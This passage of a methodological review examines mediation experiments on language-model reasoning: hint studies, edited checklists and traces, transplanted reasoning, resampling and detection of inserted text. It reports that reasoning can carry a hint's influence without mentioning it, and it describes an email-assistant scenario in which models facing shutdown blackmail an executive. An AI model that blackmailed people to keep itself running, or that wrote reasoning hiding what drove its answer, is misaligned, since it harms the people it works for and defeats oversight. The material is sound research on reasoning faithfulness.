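The last mistake can hide an effect. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 determines both the kind of reasoning and the answer in the hint example. Reasoning generated without the hint favours the hinted option if the number is below 0.2. The model then gives the hinted answer if the same number is below the probability of that answer for the given prompt and reasoning. With the hint in the prompt, this probability is 0.9 after favourable reasoning and 0.2 otherwise, so the hinted answer appears exactly when the number is below 0.2. Without the hint, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is the same. The model therefore gives the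 hinted answer 20 percent of the time with either prompt, and the natural direct effect appears to be zero when it is really 20 percentage points.

### A network that satisfies the assumption by construction

Other kinds of neural network can have the same property. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) describes a network in which every output has to pass through concepts that people can understand. In one test, the network steers a simulated aircraft that follows another. An encoder turns the aircraft's situation into four sets of numbers, one each for the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". A second component, the head, calculates the pitch and roll commands from these numbers alone.

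Their proof of mediator ignorability uses the same step as line 3 of the derivation. If we set the concepts to m, the output depends only on m and on any randomness in the head. That randomness is independent of everything earlier, including the concepts the network would have produced by itself. So the concepts and the output can't have an unmeasured common cause.

Unlike a language model, this network has no direct path from input to output, so its direct effect is zero by construction. Wang, Yao and colleagues came closer to this design by having a language model answer from its reasoning text after the software had deleted the question.

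Rountree and colleagues also measured an older network that calculates its output from concepts, and the same reasoning applies to it. It identified the two pairs of concepts with 91 and 98 percent accuracy. Yet only 50 percent of the measured effect on steering passed through the concepts that were present, as expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four. The figure was 94.5 percent in the new network, which the researchers had trained to avoid this problem. Ignorability allowed them to measure both networks correctly, but it did not ensure that the older network used the numbers labelled "climb" only when the aircraft was climbing.

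## What have mediation experiments on model reasoning found?

Several research groups have measured how much of a prompt's effect on the answer passes through written reasoning. Their results are hard to compare because the groups changed different things and sometimes used the same name for different effects. The four cells of the hint experiment help distinguish these effects. Compared with cell A, B changes only the prompt, C changes only the text, and D changes both. The natural direct effect is therefore B − A, the pure indirect effect is C − A, and the total indirect effect is D − B.

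### Changing the question

An early experiment of this kind is by Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, who changed the question itself. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became the same question about Neptune. For two of their three tasks, they asked GPT-4 for altered questions with a different correct answer, and removed the bad ones by hand. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they replaced the numbers. They then combined each question with the reasoning for the other version and measured how far accuracy fell:

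Indirect effect = accuracy(original question, original reasoning) − accuracy(original question, new reasoning)

Direct effect = accuracy(original question, original reasoning) − accuracy(new question, original reasoning)

These are A − C and A − B, so they are the pure indirect effect and the natural direct effect with their signs reversed. ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of 2023, gave these results when they used their own reasoning:

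| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (500 yes-or-no questions) | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (300 problems) | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding (175 questions) | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On the maths problems, ChatGPT mostly followed its written reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with reasoning about different numbers cut its accuracy from about 70 to 14 percent, while changing the numbers in the question made almost no difference. This reading assumes that the researchers kept marking answers against the original question. The formula does not specify this, but the direct effect of the question on the answer makes little sense otherwise, because a model that ignored the question and copied the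 old reasoning would get every altered question wrong and appear to show a large one.

GPT-4 behaved differently on the same problems. Paul and colleagues report that it often treated the inserted reasoning as mistaken and then wrote correct steps. In those cases the answer depended on those new steps as well as on the inserted reasoning, so the figure of 21.0 does not measure the effect of the inserted reasoning alone.

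Accuracy is also an awkward outcome for a mediation analysis, because the indirect effect depends on how often the reasoning is right as well as how closely the model follows it. Suppose a model always follows its reasoning, and the reasoning matches ChatGPT's accuracy of 69.2 percent on both versions of a yes-or-no question. If the two versions have opposite answers, swapping the reasoning lowers accuracy to 30.8 percent, an indirect effect of 38.4 points. With GPT-4's accuracy of 93.5 percent, the effect would be 87.0 points, and with random guessing it would be zero. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's measured effect of 15.3 points is 40 percent of what perfect reliance would give, and GPT-4's 40.0 points is 46 percent. GPT-4's much larger effect may therefore mostly reflect its better reasoning, not a greater tendency to use it.

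Differences in starting accuracy also complicate a finding about longer solutions. ChatGPT's indirect effect was 66 points on two-step maths problems but only 21 on six-step ones. The researchers conclude that models use their reasoning less faithfully as it gets longer. But models also get long problems wrong more often, so their accuracy has less room to fall.

The paper also states that GPT-4 changes its answer only 30 percent of the time when given altered reasoning. That figure matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects, which are net falls in accuracy. The share of answers that changed could be higher, because in a net fall, changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong, and changes from one wrong answer to another are not counted.

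### Effects measured with another model's text

For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues used reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the results "controlled" direct and indirect effects. They calculated these the way natural effects are calculated, but with a mediator that the model under study did not produce. The effects are not controlled effects in the usual sense, because the reasoning text differs between questions and changes when a given question is altered.

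Borrowed reasoning can show whether a model is able to follow a text. It cannot show how much of the question's effect passes through the reasoning that the model itself would write. The researchers tested ChatGPT both ways, and the results differ a good deal:

| Task | Indirect effect, own text | Indirect effect, GPT-4's text | Direct effect, own text | Direct effect, GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
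| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 57.8 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 4.6 | 27.4 | 10.8 |

The indirect effect can also be larger with another model's text than with the model's own. For Llama 2 70B on StrategyQA, it was 24.1 points with GPT-4's text and 12.1 with its own. Part of this difference may come from the quality of the reasoning, and part from how models respond to text they didn't write.

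Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning, because models trained this way often had larger direct than indirect effects. On the maths problems, the indirect effect was 27.5 points for the base Llama 2 7B and 1.4 for the chat version. But Stable Vicuna and ChatGPT, which were also trained on human feedback, had indirect effects of 45.1 and 57.8 points. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of this training.

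### Adding a hint that the reasoning does not mention

Adding a hint changes a prompt less than replacing the question does, and it leaves the correct answer the same. Zaman and Srivastava used hints to test whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence. They first released their paper in December 2025 and published it at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

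Let p(x, m) be the probability of the hinted option when the prompt is x and the reasoning text is m. The model writes text m₀ without the hint and m₁ with it. Averaged over questions, the natural direct effect (B − A) and the pure indirect effect (C − A) are:

NDE = E[p(1, m₀) − p(0, m₀)]

NIE = E[p(0, m₁) − p(0, m₀)]

The researchers used three kinds of hint to test three small models on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, and two larger models on two of those sets. The table shows how often each kind led Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models, to switch to the hinted answer on 2,376 ARC-Easy questions. It also shows which effect was larger across models.

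| Hint | How it points to an answer | Switched to the hinted answer | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | A sentence states that a Stanford professor favours the option | 1,427 (60%) | Depends on model and task |
| Metadata | XML code in the prompt contains the answer | 2,282 (96%) | Usually direct |
| Black squares | Squares mark the right options in worked examples and one option in the question | 69 (3%) | Usually indirect |

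The hint always pointed to an option the model had not chosen without it. The switching rate is therefore the hint's total effect on how often the model gives the hinted answer, at least when the model always picks its most likely token. A metadata hint was about 33 times as effective as black squares.

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the professor hint come from repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the questions. In the small models, the interval for the indirect effect excluded zero on every task. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the three tasks, and significantly smaller for Llama 3 8B on two. The indirect effect also differed significantly from zero for Llama 3.3 70B on both of its tasks, and for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on StrategyQA. On the other task, none of Qwen3-32B's reasoning texts left out the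 words of the hint, so there was nothing to analyse.

These intervals are good evidence that the reasoning can transmit a hint without mentioning it. In one example of how this might happen, the question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete, or "closed". With a metadata hint towards "open", it writes that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open.

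But that text ends by naming the answer, as do most of the researchers' other examples. If the text placed after the new prompt includes such a sentence, the model may simply copy the answer. The indirect effect would still be real, because the hint did change the text, but it would not show that the argument before the conclusion had any influence.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a metadata hint reveals the answer so plainly that the model mainly uses it directly and justifies the answer afterwards, while black squares are subtle enough to affect the answer through the reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Black squares changed very few answers, and the hints also differ in wording, position and the use of worked examples.

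The researchers also measured the combined probability of all the other options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often for this combined probability than for the hinted option, and they conclude that reasoning can work by suppressing alternatives. But if the options' probabilities always added up to one, the effects in the two analyses would be equal in size and opposite in sign. Since they differ, some probability must have moved to or from tokens that are not answer options, for instance because the model was about to write something else first.

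### How can an indirect effect be negative?

With metadata hints, Qwen3-32B had a negative indirect effect on both tasks it was tested on. When the prompt did not include the hint, reasoning written after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely than reasoning written without it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the written reasoning of reasoning models may suppress the influence of such hints.

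This does not follow from the pure indirect effect alone. Consider these invented probabilities of the hinted answer:

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | A = 0.10 | C = 0.05 |
| Hint in the prompt | B = 0.60 | D = 0.90 |

The pure indirect effect is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, but the total indirect effect is 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30. The text written with the hint might, for example, dismiss the other options without giving any reason to choose the hinted one. It would then make the hinted answer more likely when the model can still see the hint, but have no effect when it can't. The −0.05 would badly mislead someone who wanted to reduce the hint's influence, because having the model reason without seeing the hint would lower the rate of hinted answers by 30 percentage points, even if the model saw the hint when answering.

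The natural direct effect here is 0.50, so the two published effects add up to 0.45. The total effect is 0.80, and the difference of 0.35 is the mediated interaction. Zaman and Srivastava do not report the total effect for the same probabilities, so the size of this interaction cannot be calculated from their results. The switching rates cannot be used as the total effect because they count answers from all questions, whereas the mediation analysis uses probabilities from reasoning that leaves out the hint.

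### How the influence builds up sentence by sentence

Macar and colleagues studied where in the reasoning a hint takes effect by transplanting longer and longer openings of one hinted text per question. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 40 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model continued 100 times from the end of each sentence, so a text of 50 sentences required 5,000 runs.

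The hinted answer became more common as the model received more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint repeatedly influences which fact the model recalls, how it frames the evidence and whether it goes back to check. In the full set of runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces such a check, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained the hint.

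Each point on these curves measures an indirect effect through the opening of the text only. The curve shows how often the model gives the hinted answer when it starts from m₁(i) (the first i sentences of the hinted reasoning), finishes the reasoning without the hint, and then answers. The change from one point to the next includes the added sentence's influence on everything the model writes afterwards. Only the last point, which uses the whole text, comes close to cell C.

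With 100 runs per point, the standard error of a step between neighbouring sentences can reach 7 percentage points. A single curve could therefore hide small jumps, but a sentence that raised the rate by 40 points would be visible. An average over 40 questions could rise gradually even if each question had one large jump, as long as the jumps came at different places. Macar and colleagues also plot ten questions separately, and most of those curves rise gradually too. Some rise was to be expected because they chose texts that had ended in the hinted answer.

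The results are evidence against a simple account in which the model settles on the hinted answer at once and the text has no effect on that decision. A model that had never seen the hint became steadily more inclined towards the hinted answer as it read on, which is hard to explain unless the text itself was persuasive. However, the hint could also have influenced the answer directly in the original run, and the researchers could not measure that direct influence without cell B.

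### Editing checklists, queries and traces

Free-form reasoning is hard to edit in a way that has one clear consequence. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying tasks in which a fixed rule turns a structured mediator into a decision. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In one example, the checklist had produced a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item from true to false, keeping the question and the student's answer the same, and the model changed the grade to 6, as the rule requires.

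They tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it. If the mediator (the model's checklist, query or trace) was correct, they introduced an error, and if it was wrong, they corrected it. The table shows how often the decision followed from the mediator, averaged over the 12 models.

| Task | Mediator | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
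|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (1,233 cases) | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims (178) | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables (1,252) | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output (788) | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the "before" and "both times" columns, which is 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. They interpret it to mean that models seem to rely on their structures but ignore changes to them. The gap is a poor measure of this because a decision can be consistent both times only if it was consistent the first time, so the gap can never be negative and any random error makes it positive. A model that applied the rule correctly in 90 percent of cases, with unrelated mistakes before and after the edit, would have a gap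 of 9 points even if it never ignored an edit. On the table task, the gap was 7 points even though decisions became more consistent after the edit.

Comparing the "before" and "after" columns is more informative, particularly for individual models. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, predicted program outputs that agreed with its own trace 74 percent of the time, but with an edited trace only 17 percent of the time. Smaller models often followed the edited trace more closely. Since the program's code was still in the prompt, a capable model could work out the output directly. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that a prompt can affect the answer without going through the written steps.

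A model can have a good reason to ignore an edit. The standard prompt did not say that anyone might change the structure, so an altered trace looked like a mistake. Telling the models to treat the structure as the most reliable source had mixed results. With Qwen3-8B, the share of decisions that were consistent both before and after editing rose from 52 to 63 percent on chemistry grading but fell from 31 to 21 percent on factual claims. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73 percent. On factual claims, the training raised accuracy from 63 to 92 percent but hardly changed consistency after editing.

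The researchers also had models pass the structure to a software tool, which applied the rule and returned the decision. In most cases the gap then fell below 3 points. They conclude that models had often struggled to apply the rule, and that on the programming task the models had bypassed the trace. The tool does the calculation for the model, and it also lets the prompt influence the decision only through what the model passes to it. This removes both problems at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gap. Using the tool also reduced average accuracy on three of the four tasks, for instance from 40 to 30 percent on program outputs.

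### Is this a front-door design?

Somov and colleagues describe their set-up as a front-door structure. Pearl's front-door criterion, from 1995, is a way to estimate a treatment's total effect even when something unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome. It requires that the whole effect passes through the mediator, that nothing confounds treatment and mediator, and that adjusting for the treatment removes all confounding of mediator and outcome. The formula is:

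P(y | set x) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′)

The inner sum averages over the treatment x′ because the method attributes any remaining relation between treatment and outcome to confounding. But in the setup described in the same passage, the model predicts its decision from both the input and the structure, which puts an arrow directly from X to Y and breaks the first requirement. The paper's results on the programming task suggest that this direct effect matters.

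The invented hint example from earlier shows what would happen if someone used the formula anyway. Suppose half of all prompts contain the hint. Averaged over the two prompts, the rate of hinted answers is 0.15 after reasoning that does not favour the hinted option, and 0.60 after reasoning that does. The formula then gives:

With the hint: 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.51

Without it: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.24

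The estimated total effect is 0.27, but the true effect is 0.62, because the formula treats the hint's direct effect as confounding and removes it by averaging.

The label doesn't affect the measurements in *Breaking the Chain*, because the researchers never use the formula. They set the mediator themselves, so they don't need a method that deals with unmeasured causes. They estimate the mediator's effect on the decision with the input held fixed, comparing Y(x, m*) with Y(x, m). This is not an indirect effect, because the treatment doesn't change.

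### Thinking and explanation as separate texts

Reasoning models often write a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter explanation that leads to the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, treated the thinking and the explanation as separate variables. They changed one part of the run at a time and kept the rest fixed. They changed the instruction by adding a suggestion such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong, and changed the thinking or the explanation by replacing it with random reasoning. If a change significantly reduced accuracy, they drew an arrow from that part to the answer.

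DeepSeek-R1's results on multiplying three-digit numbers illustrate the method:

| Condition | Accuracy | Arrow to the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 99.0% | |
| Misleading suggestion added | 98.2% | No |
| Random thinking | 98.8% | No |
| Random explanation | 65.2% | Yes |

The researchers regard this pattern as ideal because the answer depends on the reasoning and not on an irrelevant suggestion. Across six tasks per model, they found it in 30 percent of cases for five ordinary models and 63 percent for five reasoning models. The figure was 83 percent (five tasks out of six) for DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B, whose training relied heavily on rewards for answers that software could check, and 50 percent for three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

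The suggestion test estimates a natural direct effect if the reasoning text is fixed to what the model wrote without the suggestion. This estimate excludes any effect the suggestion would have on the answer by changing the reasoning. A missing arrow from the suggestion to the answer therefore does not mean that the suggestion had no effect, and the hint experiments show that the route through the reasoning text can matter.

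The missing arrow from thinking is even easier to misread. The researchers changed the thinking but kept the explanation that the model had written after its original thinking. If the thinking affects the answer only through the explanation, this test will find no effect. To measure the total effect of the thinking, they would have had to change it and let the model write a new explanation. The result for DeepSeek-R1 therefore shows only that changing the thinking had almost no effect on the answer when the explanation stayed the same.

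Drawing arrows by statistical significance also causes problems, because significance depends on the number of questions. DeepSeek-R1 gets an arrow from the suggestion on an addition task with 500 problems, where accuracy fell by only 1.8 percent. GPT-4 gets no arrow from its explanation on a logic task with 204 problems, even though accuracy fell by 7.1 percent. The researchers use these arrows to classify a model as reasoning, explaining an answer it already had, or recalling one from memory.

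Fu and colleagues also followed a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, through 2,000 steps of training with checkable rewards. The number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four. But the average effect of the explanation fell slightly, from 61.2 to 58.7 percent of the greatest possible fall in accuracy, and the average effect of the suggestion fell from 7.5 to 5.5 percent. On one logic task, the pattern became ideal because the suggestion's effect fell from 3.1 to 1.9 percent and was no longer significant. On addition, the suggestion's effect rose from 7.2 to 20.4 percent. The training may well have made the model less sensitive to misleading suggestions on most tasks, but the rise from one ideal task to four makes the change look larger and more uniform than it was.

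Like *Making Reasoning Matter*, this study measures accuracy, so it can miss changes to individual answers that cancel out. It also counts any improvement in accuracy as zero effect. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying numbers rose from 81.6 to 84.8 percent after a misleading suggestion, so the analysis treats the suggestion as having no effect, even though it may have changed many answers.

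### Which results can be compared?

The table lists what each experiment estimated, whatever name its authors gave to the effect.

| Study | Change to the prompt | Text used as the mediator | Outcome | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues, own text | New question | The model's own reasoning | Accuracy | Natural direct and pure indirect, with signs reversed |
| Paul and colleagues, "controlled" | New question | GPT-4's reasoning | Accuracy | The same differences, for borrowed text |
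| Zaman and Srivastava | Hint | Own reasoning that does not mention the hint | Probability of the hinted option | Natural direct and pure indirect |
| Macar and colleagues | Hint | Opening sentences of one chosen text per question | Rate of hinted answers | Pure indirect, through those sentences |
| Somov and colleagues | None | Edited checklist, query or trace | Agreement with the edited structure | Effect of the mediator on the decision |
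| Fu and colleagues, suggestion | Misleading suggestion | Thinking and explanation, both fixed | Accuracy | Natural direct |
| Fu and colleagues, random text | None | Random thinking or explanation | Accuracy | Effect of one text with the other fixed |

The two hint studies are the most comparable. Both took reasoning that a model had written when given a hint and placed it after a prompt without the hint. Although they used different models and questions, both usually found that this made the hinted answer more likely. We can compare the direction of these effects but not their size, because one study averages probabilities over questions and the other counts the answers that followed 40 chosen texts.

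DeepSeek-R1 barely reacted to a misleading suggestion once its reasoning was fixed, whereas a hint attributed to a professor could have a substantial direct effect on smaller models. Some of this difference may come from how the outcome was measured, because a hint can greatly raise the probability of a wrong option without making it the most likely one, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

The 40.0 points for GPT-4 on StrategyQA are not comparable to an indirect effect of a hint. A new question is meant to change the correct answer, while a hint is only one influence among many, so the effect of a new question has far more room to be large. Experiments that edit or randomise the reasoning text should be compared separately, because they show whether a model responds to those changes but not whether a feature of the prompt would cause them.

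None of the five studies reports the total indirect effect, D − B. Zaman and Srivastava came closest, because they measured cell B, and cell D is the ordinary run with the hint. The answer probabilities from those runs would be enough to calculate the effect.

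## Does a model treat inserted reasoning as it treats its own?

Replaying a model's own reasoning after the same prompt is safe because it repeats the original computation. But to measure direct and indirect effects, we also have to place reasoning after a prompt that did not produce it.

Suppose a model has seen a hint and writes, "The professor favours B." If we place this text after a prompt without the hint, the model will still answer, so Y(0, m) has a definite value. But a model that had seen no hint would hardly ever write about a professor, so its answer may partly be a reaction to the unusual text. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by transplanting only reasoning that left the hint out, but the full indirect effect also has to include reasoning that mentions the hint.

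The answer a model gives after reading inserted reasoning satisfies consistency in the formal sense, but researchers usually want to know how much the answer depends on a step when the model writes that step itself. An experiment on inserted text can show this only if the step affects the answer in the same way whether it is inserted or written by the model. This is hard to check when positivity fails, because if the model never produces that combination of prompt and text by itself, there are no ordinary runs to compare with the experiment.

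Macar and colleagues call inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the text so far, and off-policy otherwise. Even a model's own words can be off-policy when inserted in a different context. For example, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests a model that makes navigation decisions from images. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed passage that always concluded in favour of a right turn. They took the passage from the model's own outputs to keep it statistically typical, but it can still be very unlikely next to a picture of a path that turns left.

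### Changing one digit in an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, examined how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. They produced 256 worked additions in one fixed format, based on how the model usually writes them. For 111 + 435, the main part is:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

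The researchers changed a digit and looked at the next result. For example, if they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on this number should continue with 641. Averaged over five steps, the model produced 39.3 percent of the time the result that the edit implied. At one step, it only had to copy the sum after "So the sum is". It copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

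Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half of cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of the reasoning. This doesn't follow, because the expression "541 + 5" still came just before the altered sum, and the model could have recomputed the answer from it.

In a second experiment, the model continued freely after an error. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072:

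| What the model did after the error | By hand (60) | By language model (3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labelled sample covers five different additions, each with errors at 12 positions, so its percentages are rough. Kang and colleagues regard the first two rows as signs of real reasoning and the last two as justifications for an answer the model had reached in some other way. In one justification, the model rewrote 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. Kang and colleagues concede that the corrections are ambiguous, since a model that already had the answer might also correct a step that conflicted with it.

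Few of the errors changed the final answer, but most changed what the model wrote next. Someone who recorded only the final answer might wrongly conclude that the model ignored its reasoning.

### Does the edit change how the model computes?

Kang and colleagues studied the step 511 + 30 = 541 more closely. They replaced the internal state at the edited number, one layer at a time, with the state from a run on a different addition, rather than editing the text. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 were the most likely to produce the altered sum, while those in earlier and later layers mostly produced the original. They suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits its context, so changes made after those layers go unchecked, and that the output is already fixed by the time the late layers run.

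In their last experiment, they controlled the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded patterns from 20 other additions and forced the model to use them while it processed the edited text.

| Attention pattern | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own, in response to the edited text | 21.1% |
| From 20 additions without an edit | 73.3% |
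| From 20 additions with an edit (control) | 14.7% |

The control is important because forcing any attention pattern on a model might disrupt it. Patterns from edited additions did not raise the rate, so the increase to 73.3 percent seems to come from the attention patterns of error-free text. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model draws less on a number that someone has altered. If so, a step that normally produces the next one may seem to have no effect when a researcher alters it to test it.

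Their appendix suggests a simpler explanation. The number 511 occurs twice, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. Changing only the first copy altered the next result in 9.4 percent of cases, and changing only the second did so in 21.1 percent. Changing both altered it every time, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is wrong. The final answer showed a similar pattern. The model always gave the original answer when only the last copy of the sum was changed, but it gave the altered answer 99.2 percent of the time when the last two copies were changed.

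The model may therefore use a number when its copies agree and rely on other information when they don't. It could follow the same rule in ordinary runs, where the copies nearly always agree. The edit would then have introduced a contradiction without changing the mechanism. This would also explain the attention results, since attention always depends on the text.

Other details limit what the experiments can show. The replacement states came from additions in which the new number was correct, so they may have carried further information in favour of the altered sum. Forcing attention patterns also disrupted some steps. The model sometimes wrote random numbers at the first step of the sum when given patterns from edited additions. At the copying step, forcing either kind of pattern made it less likely to follow the edit than forcing none. The model can probably also add three-digit numbers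 without writing anything down. With other prompts, and with a small DeepSeek model, most steps followed the edit almost always or almost never.

Under either explanation, the 21.1 percent figure greatly understates how much the model relies on the number. This is a problem for any method that alters numbers to find which steps matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to numbers in a step and in its context, and calls the step "decorative" if it has minimal effect on the answer. The model may rely on some of those steps but be able to repair them easily.

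### Letting the model write the replacement

Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences from different sources. In their main scenario, a model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive will wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage such a threat, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern.

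The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model at a different point. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the chosen position, and kept continuations that expressed the desired meaning. The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

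The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion. In the cases not shown in this table, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
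| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its plan only slightly more often. In maths, it ignored resampled sentences most often of all. The main evidence for resampling is therefore its larger effects on the final decision in the two email scenarios.

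Those larger effects may come partly from the resampled sentences being more specific, as well as from their being on-policy. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the particular idea before it, so it may be a better objection than a handwritten one such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go anywhere. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need off-policy sentences that were equally specific. Macar and colleagues tried having an AI agent choose sentences with the help of the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones.

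Another limit of resampling is that it only covers reasoning the model sometimes produces. If a model never raises an ethical concern at some point in its reasoning, no number of samples will contain one, so we can't use resampling to learn its effect there.

### Steps that the model writes again

A related problem is that the model may write a deleted step again later. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80 percent of runs when its reasoning contains a certain plan, and in 20 percent when it does not. If we delete the plan and the model writes it again in three quarters of runs, the rate falls only to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 percent. The plan then seems to account for 15 percentage points instead of 60.

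Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience, as follows:

1. Remove a sentence and have the model continue from that point.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one removed.
3. If the two are similar enough, remove the new sentence and continue from there.
4. Count the rounds until the idea stops coming back.

The researchers then estimated the sentence's effect using only runs in which the idea never returned. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect, a difference that was hard to see when the researchers removed each sentence only once. Runs in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison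 is imperfect.

### Recovery can hide an effect

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine open reasoning models in seven ways. They inserted, for example, false mathematical facts, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations each time. Most models still reached the right answer in most continuations, and larger models generally recovered better. This is partly because the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved.

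Models often needed more reasoning to recover. For one 14-billion-parameter model, inserting a false fact made the reasoning 15 percent longer on average, and inserting a passage from Wikipedia made it 54 percent longer, not counting the inserted text. Expressions of doubt also became more common just after most insertions and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

Even correct inserted text could make a model express doubt. In one example, the researchers inserted a valid step that another model had written. The reasoning model continued with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why. Because the step was valid, the model's doubt may have been a reaction to unfamiliar text.

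Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the reasoning so far while keeping its content, the share of the model's later sentences that expressed doubt fell from about 15 percent to 8 percent. The same 14-billion-parameter model then wrote 62 percent less, and across models, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more reliably than any other change. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. If it was, then two texts with the same content led to different results, which is direct evidence that the consistency assumption fails when we treat the content of the reasoning as the mediator.

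### Can we ask the model whether it noticed?

Asking a model whether anyone changed its reasoning may not be enough to rule out such reactions. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* When the prompt warned of possible changes, the models usually did only slightly better than chance at detecting them, and without a warning they did no better than chance. They often failed to notice even that the second half of the reasoning had been deleted. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

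But inserted text can affect a model that does not report anything unusual. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that argued against a model's usual preference, such as blockbuster games over indie games. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, moved away from the inserted position 48.6 percent of the time. When asked afterwards whether text had been inserted, it was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Across models and types of insertion, these two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

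A model may also move away from the inserted position because the question itself favours its usual answer, which would be a direct effect of the prompt. Moving away therefore doesn't prove that the model is reacting to text it didn't write.

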